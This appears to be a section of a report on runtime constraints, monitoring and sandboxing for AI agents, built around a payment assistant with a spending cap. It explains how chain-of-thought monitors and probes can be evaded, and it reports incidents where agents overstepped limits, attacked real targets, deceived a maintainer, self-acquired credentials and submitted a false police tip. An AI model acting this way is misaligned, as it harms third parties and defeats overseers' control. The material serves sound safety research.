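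Reviewing the whole plan can reveal problems that no single action shows. Suppose the plumber's invoice is for $900 and the assistant plans to send $450 today and $450 tomorrow. Each transfer is within the daily cap. A reviewer with access to the plan can tell that both transfers pay the same invoice and ask whether the user set the cap to prevent payments of that size.

Additional reviewers help less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 20% of bad plans independently, all three will miss only 0.2³ = 0.8% of them. If they are instances of one model with the same blind spot, the combined miss rate could still be 20%. A plan's wording can also influence its reviewers, for example if the agent describes the plan as very safe. The agent may also depart from an approved plan, so its actions still need to be checked separately.

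If developers keep training the agent while the reviewers are active, the review could weaken further, because the agent may learn to write plans that satisfy the reviewers, just as it may learn to get around other enforcers.

### Approving individual steps of thought

In the 2010s, Christiano explored a more thorough kind of approval. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The intended benefit, according to *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, is that such an agent would not lie to its supervisors because they would not want it to, though the post adds that this is much harder than it sounds.

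An agent that maximises ratings might search for actions that the overseer would rate highly by mistake. Christiano therefore proposed that the overseer's ratings also guide the agent's internal decisions, such as which calculation to run or which option to explore next. The overseer would not approve of a search for rating errors, so the agent would not start one.

This seems to lead to an infinite regress, because estimating the overseer's approval is itself a calculation with many steps. Christiano answers that approval stops at some level. A computer copies a number because its program contains that instruction, and nobody has to approve each copy. Simple rules of thumb could likewise guide the smallest steps of reasoning, if the overseer approves of the rules. The designer must choose the level, and any reasoning below it goes unchecked.

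Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a procedure with two learners, A and B. A proposes an action, and in 99% of cases the system carries it out immediately. In the remaining 1%, B may challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from more cautious copies of the system if necessary; otherwise, the action goes ahead. Both learners choose as if they will be scored every time.

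The procedure needs little human effort. If B challenged one in ten of the proposals it received, the operator would have to score one in 1,000 of all proposals. But it mainly provides a training signal, since 99% of harmful proposals would take effect before B could object. To make it a runtime constraint, the designer would have to run B on every proposal and delay each action until B had responded.

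MONA, a recent method that David Lindner explained on the podcast AXRP (2025), builds human approval into training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, whether or not anyone understands why they helped. MONA scores each step separately, and the score includes a human overseer's judgement of whether the step belongs to a good plan. Suppose the assistant saves a relative's account details on Monday and uses the account on Friday to get round the cap. Ordinary training would reinforce Monday's step because of Friday's success, whereas MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer approved of it on Monday. The agent therefore has no incentive to learn plans that the overseer can't understand, including those that would have worked well.

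### Monitoring what the model writes

Three kinds of tool can already apply rules to the reasoning of language models.

| | What it measures | What triggers a response | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading written reasoning** | The text a model writes before it acts | A judge's score, for example for a stated plan to evade the cap | Block the action or ask a person |
| **Activation probe** | How strongly a chosen concept appears in the network's internal numbers | A score above a threshold | Block the action or ask a person |
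| **Activation steering** | The part of those numbers that corresponds to a concept | Nothing if it runs at every step, otherwise a probe | Change the numbers and let the model continue |

Reading an agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the most widely used of the three. An action monitor can't distinguish between two $100 transfers to the user's relative, even if the assistant wrote "birthday present" before one and "this gets round the cap" before the other. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers typically have one advanced model review the actions and reasoning of another.

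*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, develops three kinds of test for how much such a monitor can find out. Intervention tests make a controlled change to the model's input and check whether the monitor detects the resulting change in the model's reasoning. Process tests use problems with known solutions and check whether the model took a valid route to the answer. Outcome tests require the monitor to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model tampered with the tests that grade its code.

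They combine the two kinds of error into one score, the square of a geometric mean:

(1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that misses 10% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 20% of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything or nothing scores zero. In practical settings, monitors that could read the reasoning did better than those with access only to actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends monitoring reasoning in addition to using other safeguards. It also warns that changes in how developers train models could make this monitoring stop working.

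### What the text leaves out

A monitor of this kind can check only what the model writes down, and models can do a growing amount of work without writing anything. The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports AISI's measurements on mathematics problems. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier.

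*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a wider set of tasks to estimate how long a person would need for tasks that Astra completes half the time without written reasoning. This time is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but Astra completed nearly all the tasks, so anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible. An earlier study, which used the same tasks and data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

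These figures matter even for simple agents. A person would need only a few seconds to think of paying the plumber through a relative's account. If Astra can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning, it does not need to write down such a short plan.

Models also leave things out of the reasoning they do write. Every model AISI tested for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, attempted to cheat. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked.

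Researchers have also measured how well models can follow instructions about their own reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test in which 13 models had to follow a rule while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. The most advanced models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

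This inability may not last. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some extra training on such instructions raised compliance by an average of 5.9% on a separate but similarly structured test. By December, according to 凤凰网科技, AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but still unreliable when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI has concluded that Astra-class models could evade its monitors of written reasoning under adversarial conditions.

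### Why better models may be harder to read

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, investigates where these changes come from. It tracks models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and their ability to control what their written reasoning contains, both of which could make monitoring harder.

The first ability improves as pretraining improves. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its success by perplexity:

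perplexity = exp( average of −ln p )

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems silently, and that some changes to the network's design also helped. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this relationship in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. draganover also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once and so does more computation before each word.

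Pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, so developers cannot easily avoid this effect without giving up capability. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They also rightly call their two measures imperfect, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out when given the chance.

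A model's control over its reasoning depends on later stages of training. Wang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase it. In OpenAI's earlier study, however, the control of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The effect probably depends on the model and on what the training rewards, so developers need to measure it for each new model, as AISI has done in its pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

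### When training penalises the text

A developer whose monitor finds a plan to evade the cap might want to penalise such plans in training. Suppose a completed payment earns 1 point and any mention of evading the cap loses 1 point. If the assistant writes "the relative's account will get past the cap" and then uses the account, it scores 0, but if it writes "the relative can pass the money on" and makes the same transfer, it scores 1. Training therefore favours the second description, so the monitor reports fewer violations while the money still goes through the relative's account.

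For this reason, OpenAI has committed to not training its most advanced reasoning models directly on the content of their reasoning. It later found that it had accidentally done so with some models, and investigated the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's conclusion that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. The reviewer broadly agrees, and writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. A small amount of such training may therefore do little harm, but OpenAI had to investigate to find out.

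Developers can instead reward reasoning for being informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing the reasoning R reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the reasoning is known. If the assistant is equally likely to pay an invoice or to ask the user, H(Y) is one bit. The mutual information is then one bit if its reasoning always makes clear which it will do, and zero if it writes "I will handle this appropriately" in both cases.

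Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. One had learned to shorten its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method needs no monitor and no labelled examples of bad behaviour, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular judge.

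However, informative reasoning may not reveal a motive. "I will send $100 to the relative" predicts the assistant's next action perfectly but doesn't show that the purpose is to get around the cap.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model converts each piece of text into lists of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network transforms. If a concept corresponds to a consistent pattern in the activations, an enforcer can look for that pattern even when the model writes nothing about the concept.

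The simplest detector is a linear probe. A developer collects activations from examples with and without the concept, then fits a list of weights w and a constant b that separate the two groups. For a new activation h, the probe computes

s = w · h + b, and then the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score s of 2 gives a probability of about 88%, and a score of −1 gives about 27%. If the threshold is 80%, the system blocks the action or alerts a person at the first score but not at the second. The calculation takes very little compute compared with running the model, so a probe can check every word.

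A probe can detect that a concept is present but not what the model is using it for. A probe trained to recognise the transfer cap would respond both when the assistant checks the remaining allowance and when it looks for a way round the cap. A probe for evasion has to be trained on examples of evasion, and if these all contain the word "limit", it may learn to recognise the word instead. A more flexible approach is to train a second model to answer questions about the activations in ordinary language, but its answers can be wrong, like any other judge's.

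When Bakker and Anwar trained models to write more informative reasoning, probes also became better at predicting unsafe responses. This suggests that how well probes work is connected to how informative the written reasoning is. A designer who adds a probe as a backup in case written reasoning becomes uninformative should therefore not assume that the probe and a text monitor fail independently, and should test them together on the same cases.

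Steering changes the activations instead of just measuring them. If v is a pattern of length one that represents a concept, the enforcer can strengthen the concept by adding a multiple of v, or remove it by subtracting the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The first number, which represented the concept, becomes zero, and the second is unchanged.

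Real networks rarely separate concepts so cleanly. The pattern for "spending cap" may also help with ordinary budgeting, so removing it could make the assistant worse at adding up bills. Later layers may be able to reconstruct the concept from the rest of the text. Steering at every step also leaves no record of what the model would otherwise have done, whereas a blocked transfer appears in a log and can alert the developers to a problem.

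### What "no reflection on X" could mean

A user might tell the assistant not to think about the transfer cap because they fear it will look for ways around the cap. This instruction could mean several things.

- **Never write about the cap.** A program can search for obvious words, and a judge can look for paraphrases, but neither covers silent reasoning.
- **Never represent the cap internally.** Probes and steering might approximate this. The assistant would then be unable to work out that $150 of the allowance is left, so it would keep requesting $200 and receiving refusals.
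- **Never let the cap affect a decision.** The assistant could know about the cap, but it would have to make the same proposals whether the cap was $500 or $5,000.
- **Use the cap only to comply with it.** This is probably what the user wants, but complying and evading start from the same facts and the same subtraction.

The third meaning is precise enough to test. If c is the cap and everything else stays the same, the rule requires

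P(action | c = 500) = P(action | c = 5,000)

The enforcer cannot tell from a single run whether the cap influences the assistant's proposals, just as it cannot check information flow in Schneider's example. Before release, developers can run many copies with different caps and compare the proposals, much as in an intervention test. But if the proposals never varied with the cap, the assistant would also be ignoring the cap when it ought to ask the user for approval.

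The fourth meaning is a rule about purpose, so it needs a judge. The judge might compare "I have $150 left, so I should ask about the rest" with "I have $150 left, so the rest can go through the relative". These are easy to tell apart when the assistant writes them out, but they differ only in the last step, which the assistant may not write down.

The same difficulty arises when an agent is banned from reasoning about its own situation. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated a model that attacked real people during a security test. The model had often reasoned that its targets were simulated. A ban on such reasoning would have removed that excuse, but it would also stop an agent from correctly noticing that it has connected to a practice server instead of the user's bank. Banning an agent from any reflection on its own work would remove the stage at which it looks for mistakes.

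Designers can sometimes move the reasoning about X out of the agent. A fixed program can keep the running total and report to the assistant only whether a proposed payment needs the user's approval. The assistant then doesn't need to know the cap or calculate the allowance, much as CaMeL's planner doesn't need to read the emails. It might still infer the cap from a series of these reports and start thinking about ways around it. The restriction on its reasoning would then have failed, but the bank tool would still block the $200 transfer.

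## Comparison with sandboxes, permissions and capability limits

A user can protect their savings from an AI assistant without checking each transfer. They could run the assistant in a sandbox, which limits where its actions can have effects, such as a computer with no connection to the bank. They could give it a standing permission to use only an account for household bills, which leaves every other account out of reach. They could also restrict its capabilities, meaning what it is able to do, by choosing a model that never learned how bank fraud works.

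Sandboxes and permissions are close relatives of runtime constraints. A firewall at the edge of a sandbox checks every connection as it happens, and Schneider counted firewalls among his enforcers. The main difference is how much information the check can use:

- **Sandbox:** allow(destination)
- **Permission:** allow(agent, tool, resource)
- **Runtime constraint:** allow(agent, history, proposed action, shared record)

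The last line uses Kaptein and colleagues' form for a rule. If two emails go through the same mail provider and the same tool, the first two checks give the same result for both, even if one contains lunch plans and the other lab results. The list omits capability restriction because it changes the agent's policy instead of adding a check. The agent then never attempts the harmful action or usually fails at it.

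Engineers often use "sandbox" for a collection of controls. The security engineer akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, divides a sandbox into seven layers, from isolation of the computer at the bottom to rules on individual actions and monitoring at the top. Qi and colleagues group shields, permission checks and sandboxes together as safeguards for the stage at which an agent acts. To compare them, this section uses "sandbox" to mean only isolation.

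### Sandboxes

A designer could run the assistant's tools in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and block every network connection except those to the user's mail provider and bank. Suppose the assistant tries to upload the bank statements to a free website to chart the household's spending. The connection fails whether the assistant came up with the upload itself or was following instructions in an attacker's email.

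Microsoft describes a real case of this kind in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment.* (2026), about a year's experience with its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Someone asked the agent to interpret a screenshot. It had no tool for reading images, so it sent the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The prompt had forbidden this, but the network allowed it. The screenshot was a test image, though it could have contained a customer's data. The agent's code now runs in a virtual machine that can reach only approved addresses.

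The assistant's sandbox would not stop it from emailing the user's lab report to a stranger, because the message would leave through the approved mail provider. A designer could close that opening too, or replace the provider with a simulated one, but then the assistant could not email the plumber either. An opening wide enough for the task will usually let through some harmful actions of the same type.

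In July 2026, AISI saw agents attempt serious harm through such an opening. Its researchers were comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents had to solve a security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm as a result.

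No agent left the sandbox or tried to. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, as AISI had intended. AISI had left the internet connection open because the agents needed to download tools, and it had not specifically told them to leave real people alone.

These numbers are a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within its intended scope, although some agents went beyond that scope even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI has mixed evidence on whether the agents believed their targets were real.

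The incident does show that isolation can leave agents' actions unchecked. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not raise an alarm until the 28th. The team then ended every run within an hour. No monitor was checking the agents' actions as they happened. AISI is now adding one that can flag or block actions outside the scope of a test, along with finer network controls, and it will require a justification whenever an evaluation gets internet access. A rule that allowed downloads but blocked posts, messages and uploads would have stopped the code submission and left the agents their tools. It would still have let some information out, since even a request for a web page carries a little data.

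### When the boundary has a hole

AISI's sandbox worked as configured, but others in 2026 were misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet.

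Such a mistake is hard to notice because a connection that should not exist works like any other. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of runs that had also been online, including a fourth incident from January that was found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

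*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can overstep. In a containment failure, the agent defeats the controls around it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into another company's systems. In an authority failure, the agent uses access it already has for something nobody meant to authorise, as in AISI's test. A stronger sandbox helps against containment failures, but it doesn't help against authority failures unless the designer also reduces the access it allows, because the agent has no need to break out.

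Anthropic has since added a runtime constraint to its sandboxes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent runs inside its own sandbox tooling and found no model that had broken through the boundary. It did find several configuration errors that models had used, but none of these compromised any outside system.

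A classifier for escapes is not designed to catch harm that an agent does on a website it is supposed to visit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, ran commands on a server, and exceeded the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one of them, a Philadelphia police site, the model submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

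Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to the headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the cut will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

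Cutting a model's internet connection certainly prevents it from sending false police tips, but it also prevents Anthropic from testing how its models behave on live websites, where customers use them. Letting the model read pages but not submit forms would restrict testing less, though it would still block searches, because a search box is a form. Distinguishing a search from a police tip requires either a list of approved sites or a judge that reviews each submission, and the judge will sometimes be wrong. A developer who needs certainty quickly may reasonably prefer to cut the connection for a while.

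### Permissions

The assistant might have permission to read the inbox, send email and pay from the household account. If an attacker persuades it to empty the user's savings, the bank refuses, because the assistant has no access to that account. But the assistant can still send the attacker the whole balance of the household account. The bank might add a daily limit to the permission, but then it has to keep a running total, which makes the limit a runtime constraint.

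Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give each program only the access its task requires. This is difficult for an agent because its tasks vary. Over a year the assistant may need to pay a plumber, a school and a tax office, so a standing permission has to cover all three, and on any given day most of that access is unnecessary. An attacker who takes over the assistant on the day of the school payment can also use the permission to pay the other two.

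Microsoft's answer is to issue authority for one call at a time. In the first version of its agent, the control software, the code the model wrote and the credentials all shared one machine. During an early test, the agent's access token expired, and the agent ended up acquiring and storing new tokens that the control software had not issued. In the current design, the agent can use credentials but never holds them. Applied to the assistant, it would work as follows:

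1. The assistant calls the bank tool to pay the plumber $100. In place of a password, the tool receives a handle, a string of characters with no meaning outside this system.
2. The tool sends its request, with the handle, to a proxy, a program outside the virtual machine.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to this tool call, this address and this operation, and that nobody has used it before.
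4. If so, the proxy puts a short-lived credential in place of the handle and forwards the request to the bank. The handle then stops working.

If the assistant emailed the handle to a stranger, the stranger could do nothing with it, whereas a password might work for months. Microsoft points out that a list of approved addresses would not give the same protection, because the agent often has to reach the same places where a thief could use a stolen credential. For example, an agent that repairs code on GitHub must be allowed to connect to GitHub, where a thief could use the credential to steal the code.

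How long a credential lasts still matters. Microsoft's *security overview* for the agent describes tokens issued separately for each tool call, but gives a lifetime of about an hour for one common type. During that hour, the token is protected more by being kept away from the agent than by its expiry time.

An agent shared by several people can also let one of them use another's rights. Suppose a teenager in the household may chat with the assistant but may not spend money. If the assistant uses a parent's bank access no matter who is talking to it, the teenager can ask it to buy a games console. Engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone with few rights can get it to use its greater rights for them. Under Microsoft's rule, the environment may narrow the rights of the person making the request, but the agent may never widen them. That person's role determines which tools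 the agent has, which memories it can read or change, and which credentials the proxy will supply. Without limits on memory, the teenager could save the note "console purchases are fine" for the parent's next session.

Bhushan extends the same idea to chains of programs. If the assistant hands the plumber's invoice to a second agent, which calls a payment service, each should receive no more authority than the one before it. A valid token alone does not show whether the user asked for this payment, so the request also has to carry a record of who authorised what, which the service can check when it makes the payment.

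### The right access and the wrong action

Even a perfectly narrow permission can allow an unwise action. Microsoft's agent had instructions to shut down certain virtual machines after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it matched the situation to an earlier case in its memory, in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down, as its permissions allowed.

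Microsoft currently lets the agent read without approval, blocks deletions, and requires a person to approve every other change. This is safe but slow, and Microsoft notes that someone who has to approve every meaningful step is still operating the system. Microsoft is building a guard that scores each proposed action on what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence behind it is current and confirmed. The guard would let the agent restart a test machine that has clearly stopped responding, but would require a person's approval to shut down a machine that other services rely on when two checks are missing. Because the guard is a runtime constraint that relies on a judge, the earlier results on misses and false blocks apply to it. Microsoft calls the guard the least settled part of its design and publishes no error rates for it.

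Some permissions can also be extended when an agent reaches their limit. Microsoft documents a procedure that lets an agent temporarily use a person's permissions for an action its own role does not allow, provided an administrator authorises it. This is practical for unusual repairs, but the limit then depends on how carefully the administrator reads the request.

People often read permission requests carelessly. The best-known measurements come from mobile phones. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. They found that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. These figures may not carry over to agents. An agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day, far more often than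 phone users installed apps in 2012, which could make people less attentive. But an administrator responsible for a company's servers has more reason to read the requests than someone installing a game.

A developer cannot tell from a log of approvals whether users read an agent's requests. If a user approves 95% of requests, they may be clicking without reading, or 95% of the requests may deserve approval. The developer could find out by occasionally inserting a fake request that the user should refuse, such as a payment to an unknown company, and ensuring that approving it has no effect. If a user read one request in six and refused every harmful one they read, 25 of 30 harmful requests would still go through.

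### Capability restriction

Suppose an email tells the assistant to break into the plumber's accounting system and alter an invoice. A model that never learned to attack computers would probably fail, even with an open network connection and no enforcer. But the same model could send $5,000 to a stranger, because that takes the same skill as sending $100 to the plumber. For an assistant that handles email and payments, most of the serious harms require only ordinary skills, and a designer cannot remove those skills without making the assistant useless.

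Capability restriction makes more sense where causing harm requires specialised knowledge. The usual method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Its effect depends on what the model can still learn from the rest of its training. Suppose a new model would score 90% on a hacking test without filtering, and its predecessor scored 30%. After the developer removes material on cyberattacks, the new model still scores 80%.

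In this made-up case, filtering doubles the failure rate, from 10% to 20%, but undoes only a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor. An attack might require five steps in a row, each as hard as a typical task in the test. If the steps are independent and the model gets one attempt at each, the unfiltered model completes the attack about 59% of the time, the filtered model 33% and the predecessor 0.2%. The filtered model would still be far more dangerous than the one it replaced. Filtering could easily fall short in this way, because the developer wants the model to write and debug software, which draws on much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

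Filtering is more promising for knowledge that ordinary tasks do not need. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as models given existing safeguards after training. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

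This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download. A person who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the enforcer, the sandbox and the permissions, but their copy still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

Filtering the training data protects less if the agent can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might after a web search. An agent with a search tool therefore needs an input rule as well, to keep that information out of its context. Filtering is also slow to correct. If it removes too much, or if a hospital has a legitimate need for the missing knowledge, the developer may have to retrain the model, whereas the user can change a transfer cap in a minute.

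### The four compared

The assistant's runtime constraints stop it from sending $5,000 to one stranger, even though the network connection is open, the permission is valid and the model is capable of making the payment. It can still send $500 to each of ten strangers, because the cap applies per recipient. A user who thought of this could add a second rule limiting the daily total.

| | Sandbox | Permission | Capability restriction | Runtime constraint |
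|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the designer must specify** | Which machines, files and networks actions can reach | Which tools, accounts and data the agent may use, and for how long | Which skills or knowledge to leave out | A test for each step, the records it reads and a fallback action |
| **Use of context and history** | None | Little, unless the runtime issues access for each task | None | As much as the rule needs |
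| **Where safety still depends on the model** | Everything inside the boundary and through its openings | Every use of the access it has | Harms that take only ordinary skills | Cases the rules do not cover or the judge misses |
| **What happens when the mechanism fails** | An accidental opening may go unnoticed for months | A stolen credential works until it expires or someone cancels it | Retraining or a search tool brings the knowledge back | A fail-closed enforcer halts the work, while an overlooked path or a judge's miss lets harm through |
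| **Cost to useful work** | Tasks that need outside access become impossible | Delays while people approve extra access | Legitimate users lose the skill too | False blocks, and the labour of writing and testing rules |
| **Fit with learning** | The agent can make mistakes safely, but may learn habits that are harmful outside | Experience changes how the agent uses its access | Later training may teach the skill | Blocks alter the training data, and the agent may learn ways around them |

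In the last row, sandboxes have the advantage during early training. An agent that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, and in a simulated bank those mistakes do no harm. But the agent may learn that transfers never do any damage, and then act on that lesson with a real account. The evolution strategy in Langlois and Everitt's experiment did worse, learning to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Permissions stay the same while the agent learns, but their effects may change. Microsoft's agent always had permission to shut down machines, and a memory of an earlier case led it to use that permission at the wrong moment.

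Capability restriction and runtime constraints fail in nearly opposite cases (see the row on trust). Removing a skill helps against dangers that require it, even if nobody has described them in detail. A runtime constraint applies to even the simplest action, such as a payment, but only if someone has written a rule for it. Capability restriction is therefore more useful to a company worried about novel cyberattacks, while runtime constraints are more useful to a household with a payment assistant.

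### Combining them

If the sandbox, the permission and the runtime constraint must each allow an action before it takes effect, their failure rates can be multiplied only when they fail independently and all apply to that action. Under those conditions, a sandbox that fails in 1% of cases and a judge that misses 10% would together let through 0.1% of harmful actions. The sandbox does not apply to the email with the lab report, because the mail provider is on its list, so the risk is the judge's 10%. A designer should therefore consider each harmful action separately and count only the mechanisms that could stop it.

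The mechanisms also depend on one another. A designer can rely on a check on the email tool only if the sandbox closes the other routes out of the computer. The proxy that issues credentials is a good place for an enforcer, since the assistant cannot pay anyone without going through it. Isolation also keeps the agent away from the enforcer's code. Microsoft moved its controls out of the agent's virtual machine because an agent can inspect and switch off a program that shares its machine.

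Secrets that turn up in ordinary text need another control. Microsoft's agent once found a password in a customer's files, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it. A sandbox or credential proxy would not have prevented this, because the agent's job was to read the files. Microsoft is testing an input rule that removes recognised secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it.

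akingscote expects developers of security tests to move from single sandboxes to whole collections of connected controls, which would have to process millions of signals quickly enough to act on them. Each part added to such a collection is one more thing to configure correctly, and configuration errors caused several of the incidents of 2026.

All these mechanisms can fail when their designers overlook a way around them. Microsoft found that an action it had blocked through one tool was still possible through another, and that an outside tool could quietly extend what it did after Microsoft had approved it, so a permission granted for one purpose came to cover others. In *Deep Ignorance*, the overlooked route would be a search tool that returns the filtered knowledge. Testing each control separately does not find such gaps, so Microsoft's reviewers start from the effect and ask whether the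 agent could bring it about some other way.

Decisions about access can also go out of date. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The same could happen to a list of approved addresses, a filter on training data or a cap that the user set when the assistant handled only small bills. An expiry date would at least force somebody to review the decision.

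When all the mechanisms allow an action, people are the last protection, but an unreliable one. In AISI's test, an alert maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The household may have nobody that alert. Without a rule on where the account number came from, the forged $400 invoice would get past all four mechanisms, because the payment goes to an approved bank, comes from an account the assistant may use, takes no unusual skill and stays under the cap.

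## Whether constraints hold as agents become more capable

The user can stop the forged $400 invoice with one more rule, which requires account numbers to come from a list of saved payees. A stranger or a badly trained assistant still trying to get the money then has to find another route, and there may well be one. People who disagree about constraints on very capable agents mostly disagree about whether this cycle of new rules and new workarounds ever ends.

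### The nearest unblocked strategy

Alignment researchers call the pessimistic view the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. An agent that searches for plans ranks them by some criterion, such as how likely each is to get an invoice paid. If a designer blocks the best plan without changing the criterion, the search returns the best plan that remains. This plan is often similar to the blocked one, because whatever made the blocked plan rank highly usually makes its variants rank highly too.

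Suppose the plumber is owed $200, only $150 of the allowance is left, and the assistant scores its options like this:

| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Send the plumber $200 | 10 |
| Send $200 to a relative, who passes it on | 9 |
| Email the plumber a $200 gift card | 8 |
| Ask the user | 6 |

The assistant ranks asking the user last because the user may be busy or refuse. The designer has to block three other plans before the assistant will ask. If the designer thinks of only two, the assistant will choose the third and buy a gift card. A more capable assistant will find more plans that score above 6, so rules that blocked all such plans for one model may miss some that its successor finds.

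The argument was first made about penalties in an AI's objective, but it also applies to an enforcer, because blocking a plan doesn't change the agent's reasons for preferring it. Similarly, when a government outlaws a profitable tax arrangement, accountants often find a legal one that is almost the same.

An early example from software is Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each fleet to hold back some ships as fuel tenders. Eurisko's design used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The tournament directors slowed such swaps from 1982. According to Lenat, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. One loophole allowed a damaged ship to sink itself so that it would not make the rest of the fleet less agile.

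### An exact rule and a vague one

The problem is predictable under three conditions:

- The agent searches for ways to reach a goal, so a substitute can serve as well as the original.
- The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described every relevant substitute.
- The agent has no exact account of what people value in that domain.

The running example meets the condition about searching if training has rewarded the assistant for completing tasks, because the invoice is still unpaid after a refusal. An assistant that took the refusal as evidence about what the user wants would not meet the condition, and would stop ranking the relative's account highly.

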